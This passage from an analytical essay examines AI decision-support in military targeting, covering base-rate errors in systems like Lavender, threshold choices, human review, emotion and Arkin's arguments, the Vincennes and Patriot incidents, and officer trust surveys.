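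Some errors may come from how people treat missing information rather than from fear or anger. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, asked 464 American adults about a pilot who could bomb a farmhouse in Iraq. Inside were a maker of chemical weapons for the Islamic State and a second person, whose description varied between participants. The share who said the pilot should bomb the farmhouse was 24.2% when the second person was an innocent farmer, 77.9% when he was an enemy soldier, and 58.5% when participants knew nothing about him.

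If participants weighed the unknown person as a mixture of the farmer and the soldier, the 58.5% figure implies that they thought he was roughly 64% likely to be a soldier. Under the law of armed conflict, officers should presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Participants also rated the unknown person as more deserving of death than any of the civilians, including a man who agreed with the Islamic State's extremism.

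The participants were online volunteers with no military training and nobody's life at stake, so trained analysts may do better. Even if they don't, the result does not clearly favour software, because programs learn from examples that people have labelled. If those people assumed that unknown men near a target were fighters, the program would repeat the assumption for everyone it scored.

### How a good detector can flag mostly civilians

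When a system searches a whole population, most of the people it flags can be civilians even if it wrongly flags only a small share of them. This problem does not arise when an analyst is asked about one suspect. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 (3%) are militants. A system that catches 90% of the militants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 27,000 militants and 48,500 civilians. Only 36% of the 75,500 people on its list would be militants.

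The 3% is the base rate, the share of the population who are militants. The 36% is the system's precision, the share of those it flags who are militants. Precision is low because civilians outnumber militants by 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians means that many are wrongly flagged. The system classifies about 95% of the population correctly, which is less than the 97% a program would get by labelling everyone a civilian.

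Precision also varies from place to place with the share of people who are militants. In a district where 1% of people are militants, the same system with the same two error rates would have a precision of 15%. An officer who had learned how far to trust its flags in one town could trust them far too much or too little in the next.

If such a system scores people, as Lavender reportedly did, both its error rates depend on the threshold, the score at which someone counts as a suspect. The table applies three possible thresholds to the invented example, keeping the 3% base rate.

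| Threshold | Militants flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29,100 | 116,400 | 20% | 900 |
| Middle | 27,000 | 48,500 | 36% | 3,000 |
| High | 18,000 | 4,850 | 79% | 12,000 |

The software is the same in all three rows, and more data would not show which threshold is correct. Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds 9,000 militants and 43,650 civilians to the list, or nearly five civilians for each militant. Going from the middle to the low one adds 2,100 militants and 67,900 civilians, or about 32 for each. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many listed civilians are acceptable for each additional militant, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

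How sure a commander should be before flagging someone as a militant depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a militant, *C* the harm of wrongly flagging a civilian, and *M* the harm of missing a militant. Flagging the person causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and not flagging them causes *pM*. Flagging does less harm only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). A commander who thinks a wrongful flag is nine times as bad as a miss should set the threshold at 90%, and one who thinks them equally bad should set it at 50%. The software can estimate *p*, but people have to choose *C* and *M*. The formula leaves out the law, which does not let a commander treat civilians as targets merely because he puts a low value on *C*.

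The right threshold also depends on where the system is used. Manson told Bateman that people in the military expect to tolerate more errors in a Pacific war zone that commercial ships have had time to leave than in a city. A wrong detection in such a war zone is less likely to be a civilian. *C* might be lower if the software only prompts a second look.

The formula works only if the score is a real probability. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance that a man is a militant only if somebody has checked that about 80 in every 100 people with that score, in that population and at that time, were militants. Otherwise the score only ranks him above someone with 70. An officer can use that ranking to decide whom to investigate first, but not to judge whether the evidence against the man is strong enough.

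### How many errors a reviewer removes

A second person can remove some of the wrong names from a target list, but how many depends on what that person examines. The officers who described Lavender said that it had marked about 37,000 people and that a sample check had found 10% of its selections wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants.

An analyst checks every file against her own sources. She catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the true cases. This removes 2,220 of the people wrongly marked as militants and leaves 1,480. She also rejects 3,330 militants, so she approves 31,450 names, of which 4.7% are wrong. Her review cuts the error rate by more than half, but it removes three militants from the list for every two other people.

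A colleague checks only that each target is a man. Nearly everyone wrongly marked is also a man, so the check removes almost none of the errors. If 2% of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, he would remove 74 names, and 9.8% of the targets he approved would still be wrong.

Another colleague rejects one name in ten at random, or 3,700 in all. He discards correct and incorrect identifications in the same proportion, so 10% of the names he approves are still wrong. A headquarters therefore can't use the number of rejections to show that its review works.

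The first analyst did well because her sources were independent of the program's. If she had read the same phone records, she would often have found the same men suspicious. If she had therefore caught only 20% of the errors instead of 60%, the error rate would have been 9.0%, with 2,960 errors remaining, even if she had spent just as long on each file.

The starting figure of 10% is also uncertain. The officers spoke of a sample of several hundred. If it held 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The check also covered only people whom Lavender had selected, so it could not show how many militants the program had missed.

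### When nobody can check the answer

A larger check would reduce sampling error, but the 10% figure has a more serious problem, which is that the army's own intelligence staff decided which selections were correct. If such staff misjudge one man in five, a perfect program will appear to misjudge one in five as well, and no program can appear better than the staff. Testers can park a real tank in a field and see who finds it, but they have no equivalent test for membership of an armed group.

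Secrecy causes part of the difficulty, and a captured membership list might settle some cases. But people also disagree about what the word "militant" covers. A man may draw a salary from the group, run errands for it, or have left it years ago. The legal question is instead whether he is a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), a critique of American strikes in Somalia, sets out the test for direct participation. The person's act must cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side. The critique argues that possessing a weapon or travelling does not cause harm directly enough to meet this test.

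Two lawyers who knew all the facts about a driver who brings food to fighters might still disagree about whether he could lawfully be attacked. Two programs, each trained on one lawyer's answers, would disagree in the same way. Calling one program more accurate would only mean siding with the lawyer whose answers it was trained on.

Evidence gathered after a strike seldom settles whether the target was judged correctly. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces confirm five deaths. The Intercept (2019) reported experts' concern that, under looser targeting standards, the military may count dead civilians as combatants. If so, looser standards also make targeting look more accurate, because fewer of the dead are counted as mistakes. A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia acknowledged that a woman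 and a child had died but found that those responsible had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023). A measure of error that counted only departures from procedure would therefore show none in this strike.

These problems affect human analysts as much as software, but some comparisons are still possible. A recommendation contains smaller claims that an army can check, such as whether a building was in use as a school or whether the named man was carrying the phone, and it could score the analysts and the software on those. An officer might then learn that the software was better at linking phones to addresses and the analysts were better at working out who was holding the phones, even if the legal status of some people remained in dispute.

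### Whether people and algorithms do better together

In a 2024 review in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from fields well outside targeting. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to do well when the person was better than the AI and badly when the AI was better. In a test on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 90%. In a test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%.

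The experiments ran from 2020 to 2023, with weaker AI than an officer would use now. Stronger AI would not necessarily make teams of people and AI more accurate. If software has since become more accurate than people at more tasks, then by the same pattern human intervention would now lower accuracy more often.

Another invented example shows why. An algorithm is right in 90% of cases and an analyst in 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they agree on 700, and 675 of those shared answers are right. They disagree on the other 300, where the algorithm is right 225 times and the analyst 75 times. An officer who always followed the algorithm would get 900 cases right. Picking the right answer in every disagreement would raise the total to 975, while tossing a coin to settle each one would lower it to 825. To do better than the algorithm alone, the officer has to pick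 the right answer in more than three-quarters of the disagreements.

The example also suggests that the weaker source can help the officer decide which cases to check. When the two sources agree, they are right 96% of the time, so the officer could concentrate on checking the 300 cases where they differ. This helps less if both sources rely on the same data, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

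The Air Force trials leave the question open because they mostly compare people who have tools with people who don't. In the first trial, crews with the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as crews without them, but the software might have done as well or better if nobody had edited its answers. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in the third, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The Air Force could show whether staff reliably improve such plans by publishing the share that were valid after editing, alongside the 97% for the best tool and the 48% for people. For targets, an officer would need the same comparison and a record of whether the person or the tool was right when they disagreed.

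## Whether removing emotion improves targeting decisions

The Air Force put its planners under stress, but none of them had just lost a friend or had to approve a real attack. People may judge worse in war than in any such trial, and some supporters of algorithms expect software to do better there because it has no emotions. The Israeli officer who preferred a "statistical mechanism" to a bereaved soldier said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". He may have meant that grief doesn't change the software's output, or that it doesn't change the decision to attack. The second claim goes further, because people make that decision. He may also have meant that the decision was easier to live with, which could be true even if the decision was wrong.

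### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out the best-known version of the argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots that fire weapons, as distinct from software that advises an officer, could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfect. *War criminality* (Article 36, 2022) quotes a summary by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in which Arkin's machines "wouldn't seek revenge" and "wouldn't get angry or scared".

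Fear affects targeting decisions because soldiers have to protect themselves. If a stranger walks towards a checkpoint with something in his hand, a soldier who waits for a better look may die. A robot can wait, since the army can replace it. Anger matters most after soldiers lose one of their own. At Haditha in November 2005, American marines killed 24 Iraqis after a roadside bomb killed one of their comrades. Arkin also thought that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect, which is one explanation for the Vincennes crew's mistake about Flight 655.

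Only part of Arkin's argument applies to decision-support systems. An officer in a headquarters is seldom within range of the person on the screen, so he gains little from a system that has no need to protect itself. A decision-support system also leaves the angry person in charge, whereas Arkin's robot replaces him.

Thorne (2020), in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper for the US Naval War College, argues for software that helps people decide. He retells two experiences of Lucas Kunce, a marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a man who they believed was throwing a grenade, but he was holding a shoe. Another time, one of his marines shot a young girl in a car that the unit had mistaken for a bomb. Fear probably contributed to both deaths. But software that recognised the shoe would help a calm soldier in bad light as much as a frightened one, so these cases support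 giving soldiers better information more than removing emotion.

Arkin himself wanted to keep some counterpart of emotion in robots. He and Patrick Ulam designed an "ethical adaptor" that tracks a value they called guilt. The value rises when an attack harms more civilians than the robot predicted, and as it passes set limits, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. The design is based on the idea that guilt is useful because it makes people more careful after they have done harm.

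### What a survey of American troops can show

Some of Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a US Army report on troops in Iraq. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The survey was the first in the series to include questions about ethical behaviour, which commanders had requested to improve training, as Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*.

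Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007). More than a third of the troops would have allowed torture to save a comrade, and one in ten reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. The most important result for Arkin's argument is that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, according to Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, in Gulf News' *US troops admit abuse*. She says the same of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and of those with symptoms of mental illness.

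These groups overlap, so it is hard to tell how much anger itself contributed. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 soldiers patrol towns every day and 18% of them mistreat somebody, while the other 500 stay mostly on base and only 2% do. Patrolling also makes soldiers angry, so 300 of those on patrol are angry, compared with 100 of those on base. Suppose too that anger has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Then 56 of the 400 angry soldiers (14%) mistreat somebody, and so do 44 of the 600 others (7%). One soldier in ten does so overall, and angry soldiers are nearly twice as likely to, as in the survey, even though calming them down would not prevent any of the mistreatment.

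Anger very probably causes some mistreatment. But even if it caused the whole difference in this example, lowering the angry soldiers' rate of mistreatment to that of the other soldiers would only reduce the number of offenders from 100 to 73.

The survey also relied on troops to report their own conduct. Some probably hid offences for fear of punishment, and if angry soldiers were more willing to admit them, the survey would exaggerate the link between anger and mistreatment. Soldiers with harsh opinions also don't always act on them. In the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, Pollock says that anger is normal after traumatic events and that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. His claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who reported mistreatment, though far more troops accepted torture than admitted to abusing anyone.

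The survey figures come from troops who met civilians face to face, so they are little evidence about analysts who choose targets, and a program that ranks suspects can't stop a marine from kicking a man during a house search. Armies can also try to reduce anger or control its effects. David Petraeus, then commander of the forces in Iraq, wrote to his troops that they must not let their emotions lead them to "hasty, illegal actions". The Army added battlefield ethics to its courses for junior leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Only 5% of soldiers had taken rest leave within the region, according to the same article, although they had been deployed for nine months on average. More leave might have helped, but it would have done less for the Israeli officer's unit, where he said everyone had lost somebody. Arkin's argument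 is strongest for such a unit.

The effect of emotion on judgement depends on the emotion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment that prompted Americans to feel either fear or anger about terrorism. Fear raised their estimates of future risk, and anger lowered them. If analysts react in the same way, a frightened analyst will see more threats than an angry one, though the angry analyst may be more willing to attack the threats he does see.

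### Vengefulness in the Israeli experiments

*Black Box Warfare* is more relevant to targeting because the Israeli personnel in the study approved or refused strikes. A reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the article's tables, lists vengefulness towards the adversary among the traits associated with higher approval, along with being male and politically conservative. In its abstract, *Black Box Warfare* says more generally that trust in military AI varied with "individual predispositions".

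The researchers could randomly assign whether a participant received information from a person or the system, but they couldn't assign vengefulness. Vengeful participants may also have differed from the others in their politics, their combat experience or whom they had lost. The link is therefore a correlation, like the one between anger and mistreatment in Iraq, though it concerns a decision much closer to the one an officer makes.

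Testing the argument that unemotional machines would improve targeting requires knowing whether vengeful people also approved more strikes when the information came from the system. Shereshevsky does not discuss this in his summary of the experiments, and the abstract and the comment do not settle it. Suppose that, on a human officer's information, vengeful participants approve 70 strikes in 100 and the others approve 60. On the system's information, the others approve 50. If vengeful participants now approve 60, the system has made both groups more cautious without weakening the effect of vengefulness. If they approve 50, it has removed the effect, as Arkin might have hoped. If they still approve 70, the gap between the groups has doubled. An overall link between vengefulness and approval is compatible with all three results.

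The system probably won't remove the effect completely, because the same person still makes the decision and still hates the enemy. A recommendation with reasons might weaken the effect by directing attention to the evidence. The researchers could test this by comparing vengeful participants with the others separately for each source of information.

### How feeling enters an automated process

Emotion can affect a targeting decision through choices people make long before an officer gives final approval. For instance, if furious analysts label the training examples and apply the word "militant" loosely, the program will keep reproducing their definition after their anger has passed.

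According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*, one of the six officers who described Lavender said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. On this account, the broader definition changed whom the machine flagged, even though its calculations were no more emotional than at other times.

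A commander might lower the threshold score because he has carefully estimated the threat or because he wants revenge, and the resulting target list would be identical.

A commander also decides how many civilians an attack may kill. For a strike on a junior militant, the limits that the officers recalled ranged from 5 to 20 civilians, which would allow up to 5,000 to 20,000 civilian deaths over 1,000 strikes. One intelligence source told +972 that the policy was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge". The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) quotes another source as saying that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, it is because someone in the army "decided it wasn't a big deal".

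Politicians can also add pressure. Two days into the war, Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff said the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, according to a newspaper account that Ben Daniel (2026) repeats in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. After 35 days the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

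These accounts show how much of the decision was open to human feeling. They do not prove that grief or revenge determined the settings, since a calm commander with ruthless aims could have chosen the same ones. The Israeli military and its critics both say that people make the decisions. If they are right, the machine's lack of emotion can't have kept emotion out of those decisions. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the military says that trained people make its targeting decisions. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine for *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed the deaths in Gaza to concerted human decisions.

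The evidence does support the narrower claim that, given the same data, program and threshold, a man's score will be the same even if the analyst on duty went to a funeral that morning. In peacetime, an army could set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, and require a written reason for any later change. Investigators could then at least see how these settings changed after an attack like that of 7 October, whereas it is much harder to reconstruct how a hundred grieving analysts changed their standards.

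### Mercy towards people whom soldiers could lawfully kill

Emotion also stops people from killing. *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), by the political philosopher Michael Walzer, collects soldiers' memories of enemies they could have shot but did not. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, saw a half-dressed man running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire because the man no longer looked to him like a fascist, only like a fellow human being. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, aimed at an Austrian who was lighting a cigarette, but found he could not shoot a man who was alone like that.

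These enemies were soldiers, so the law allowed the men to fire. A robot that killed them all would fully meet Arkin's standard, which is obedience to the law. His comparison therefore does not count mercy beyond what the law requires as a merit. Shereshevsky's concern about the loss of restraint has a similar basis.

Mercy is also unreliable, because it can depend on who holds the gun. Robert Graves, another of Walzer's examples, saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. People may also find it easier to pity somebody who resembles them, and a spared soldier may kill somebody the next day.

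Compassion can also lead soldiers to uphold the law. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and the villagers they were about to kill. Fear and rage probably help explain the massacre, and pity probably helps explain why Thompson intervened. A force without emotions might not have committed the massacre, but if its orders or data had been wrong, no one in it would have been moved by pity to intervene.

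Nobody has measured whether emotion causes more wrongful killings than it prevents. The available evidence is biased against emotion, because a massacre may lead to an inquiry, while a decision not to fire usually leaves no record. The published results of the Iraq survey similarly cover anger but not pity.

How much mercy an algorithm removes depends on what it replaces. An analyst who works only from phone records never sees the target, so replacing that analyst with a program removes little chance of pity. Replacing a drone crew that has watched a man play with his children for three days removes more. Dobos and colleagues describe a longer-term concern, called "moral deskilling", that people who leave hard choices to software will lose the ability to make them. Their experiment with short video clips was not designed to test this.

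### Killing as a detached procedure

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that detachment is part of what makes some killing wrong. They open with letters between the German philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and later felt immense guilt. Anders feared a world in which people would take part in terrible acts unknowingly and indirectly, like screws in a machine. Renic and Schwarz see the same danger in autonomous weapons, whose defenders present a lack of passion as a moral advantage.

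Their argument draws on the history of systematic killing, including the way the Nazis classified people. A system first turns a person into a member of a category, which makes it easier to forget that he has rights. Killing then becomes a series of routine tasks, and the people who carry them out feel less responsible for the result. Utrecht University's summary of the article describes this as the dehumanisation of both victims and perpetrators. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) makes a related case using the social psychologist Herbert Kelman's argument that routine weakens moral restraint because people no longer face a fresh decision each time.

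The article concerns autonomous weapons, but in Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz applies its argument to decision-support systems such as Lavender, which she says marginalise human agency and push killing towards speed and scale. Language can have a similar effect without software. In their Lieber Institute article, Dorsey and Moffett argue that terms such as "collateral damage" sanitise the violence they describe. Israeli officers use the acronym NAZA for collateral damage, and an expected death count labelled with an acronym is easy to read quickly.

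The historical comparison is weaker evidence against cold judgement than it appears. The Nazis killed systematically but also spread hatred of their victims, so their crimes don't show the effect of detachment alone. Every large army also kills by procedure. NATO's target boards, for example, divide the work among many people under a procedure meant partly to protect civilians. An argument against algorithms in particular would need to separate procedures that make someone consider the individual from those that let everyone avoid it. By their own account, the officers who checked only whether a target was male could avoid considering the individual, while a board that asks who else lives in the house cannot, whether or not software suggested the target.

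Another objection, raised by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in 2023, is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his emotions, which real soldiers in combat don't do reliably. Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Heller's point is a good answer to anyone who assumes that soldiers are usually merciful. It is weaker against a worry about scale, because even a very flawed soldier can kill only so many people before he has to stop, while a detached procedure can continue for months without anyone having to be cruel.

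### Whether the machine makes killing easier to bear

The Israeli officer's remark is direct evidence that at least one person found the work easier because of the machine. Dobos and colleagues describe a possible explanation, "moral buffering", in which people rely on a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt or shame. They may do so unconsciously. If a decision turns out disastrous, they can share the blame with the system or whoever authorised it.

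Other officers seem to have found less relief. The documentary *NAZA*, which the Guardian produced and Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Some speak of guilt and shame, as Ullekh NP (2026) reports in *Where Israeli military, intel officials are shown talking of guilt, shame*. People who feel guilty may be more willing to talk to film-makers, so the 24 are unlikely to be typical. Some may also have been sources for Abraham's earlier articles. Still, their testimony is enough to show that an algorithm does not reliably protect its users from remorse.

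The relief may also be temporary. An officer who approves dozens of names a day may feel little at the time but a great deal two years later, after seeing photographs of the houses. Eatherly's guilt also came after the bombing. Discomfort that comes only after the attacks can't make anyone hesitate to approve them.

Relief does not necessarily make people approve more attacks. Ben Daniel argues that a killing "reduced to a procedure is easier to carry out", but participants in the Israeli experiments were averse to the system, which suggests the opposite. Perhaps they felt no relief, since nobody was going to die, or perhaps they felt it and still distrusted the system. Less distress might improve an exhausted officer's judgement, or it might remove the unease that would have made him recheck the file. To find out, researchers would have to measure participants' distress alongside their decisions,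 and include some targets that the evidence does not justify attacking.

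## What brings officers' trust into line with a system's reliability

Even a calm officer can trust a system too little or too much. Air defence crews have made both mistakes. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from their Aegis combat system and shot down an airliner. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews believed wrong data and shot down two friendly aircraft. A remedy for one mistake can make the other more likely, so armed forces need to know which mistake their officers tend to make before choosing a remedy.

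### An airliner and a missile that did not exist

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. A sailor on the ship picked up a transponder code used by Iranian F-14s and labelled the airliner an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had aimed his equipment at the airfield and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically.

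Another sailor then repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) suggests two explanations, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack perceive what fits that expectation. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain had less than a minute to make his final decision.

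Aegis supplied accurate sensor data, but people had to work out what the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system could do when they claim that it had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

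The system may also have contributed to the confusion. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, explains in *The Fog of War* that the captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. The reply that 4474 was descending correctly described the jet, not the airliner. The crew of Vincennes trusted the system's data too little, but the commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, made the opposite mistake. He had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own.

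Hawley (2007) investigated the Patriot shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, he reports that operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training never covered this. The Patriot community's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". When the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and they fired.

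Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then put the launchers on standby so that somebody could check before the system fired. Radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready status, meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

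Patriot's error rate per engagement matters more to an operator than its error rate per flight, because the operator has to make a decision only when the system reports a threat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the campaign. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were mistakes. Measured against all flights, it shot down only about one in 20,000, a rate that would have made the crews' trust look reasonable. As with a program that scores a whole population, rare errors made up a large share of the alarms because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles.

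### How doctrine shaped reliance on Aegis and Patriot

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation. In both, people can identify contacts themselves or let the software do it, and they can authorise each shot or let the system fire unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues therefore trace the crews' different habits to the Army's preference for automatic engagement and the Navy's preference for human decisions. Staffing also differed. Two people in a van conducted a Patriot engagement, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify a contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

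The Navy training manual quoted on faulty equipment is weaker evidence than it seems. It dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct reply from it. A crew that distrusted its equipment could therefore follow the manual and still shoot down an airliner.

Patriot's history is better evidence that doctrine matters. According to Hawley, when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because people could not react fast enough, and the apparent success made it the normal way to operate. The automatic mode had been available all along, but the Army changed its instructions and expectations. It also cut operators' training and put less experienced people in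 the crews.

By default, a targeting headquarters can either let a name the software has flagged go forward unless somebody objects, or hold it back until an officer has recorded evidence from another source. The second rule takes more time but guards against automation bias. It may also lead officers to reject good advice if their other source is less reliable than the software.

### What senior officers say affects their trust

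In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, asked nearly a hundred officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust various military uses of AI. He used a conjoint experiment, which estimates how much each feature of something affects people's opinion of it (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a war with a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

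Every feature varied at random, so the highly precise technologies had, on average, the same mix of other features as the less precise ones, and the difference in their ratings measures the effect of precision. Officers rated technologies with maximum precision 0.70 on average and those with moderate precision 0.59. The difference of 0.11 is a little under half a step on the original five-point scale. The table gives this and other effects from Lushenko's basic model.

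| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |

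Trust did not clearly differ by whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by which other countries had adopted it. US regulation raised trust about as much as international regulation. Lushenko estimates that combining full autonomy with strikes lowers trust by 0.12.

The article presents these as findings about AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the scenario said only that US Army forces had adopted "a new AI-enabled military technology". In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko described the same survey as one about working with AI on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. The results on strikes, precision and civilian deaths are relevant to targeting, though the penalty for full autonomy concerns machines that act without supervision more than software that advises an officer. None of the results isolates strategic advice,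 such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko argues that officers probably use similar criteria at every level, and suggests that researchers who doubt this add explicitly strategic scenarios.

The effect of precision is encouraging, because calibrated trust should rise with reliability. But the survey gave officers each technology's precision, which an officer in a headquarters would have to find out. The ratings also seem to mix belief that a system works with approval of its use. An officer might say he distrusts a system that kills a thousand civilians even though he expects it to work as designed. International regulation raised trust almost as much as maximum precision did, although an officer can't judge from a treaty whether a particular recommendation is right.

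In November 2023 Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, especially when these contributed most to the mission. An inaccurate system can be useful enough to justify using it, but its usefulness is no reason to believe its output. A cadet who confuses usefulness with accuracy could approve a strike on weak evidence because the mission is important.

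### Training that includes the system's mistakes

Training can teach operators where a system fails and what each of its modes will do. Either lesson might have helped the Patriot crews. The Defense Science Board recommended replacing drills that have a known answer with exercises that include "unbriefed surprises", confusing situations that trainees do not know are coming.

The Army made some of these changes. Its instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that operators still changed jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The unit that tested one upgrade in 2006 had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. These results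 show that light retraining was not enough, but they are weaker evidence about the longer training Hawley wanted, because the Army never fully provided it.

Even long training may not prepare people for fear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the Vincennes crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced the pressure of a real fight. The main burden is time. A crew that spends another month in a simulator is unavailable for that month, and an experienced operator who stays in the job can't take the posting that would lead to promotion. A desktop course would take less time. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes one that Army researchers developed to introduce less experienced crews to complex decisions.

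Poor training can also widen the gap between trust and reliability. Crews who have mastered only a routine may think they are ready for combat. Trust can carry over from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a capable automated car went on to trust other cars that might be less capable. An officer who moves from a well-tested image classifier to a new program for scoring suspects might make the same mistake, especially if the two programs share a screen.

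Armies can also use the promise of training to avoid fixing a machine. Hawley found that people who developed and tested Patriot often dismissed problems with human performance as training issues to fix later, and that most of these problems never received attention. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems. It recommends certifying systems before the military awards a contract, to establish where they can be trusted and where they are likely to fail. Instructors could then teach officers about the faults found during certification.

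### Explanations can help or persuade

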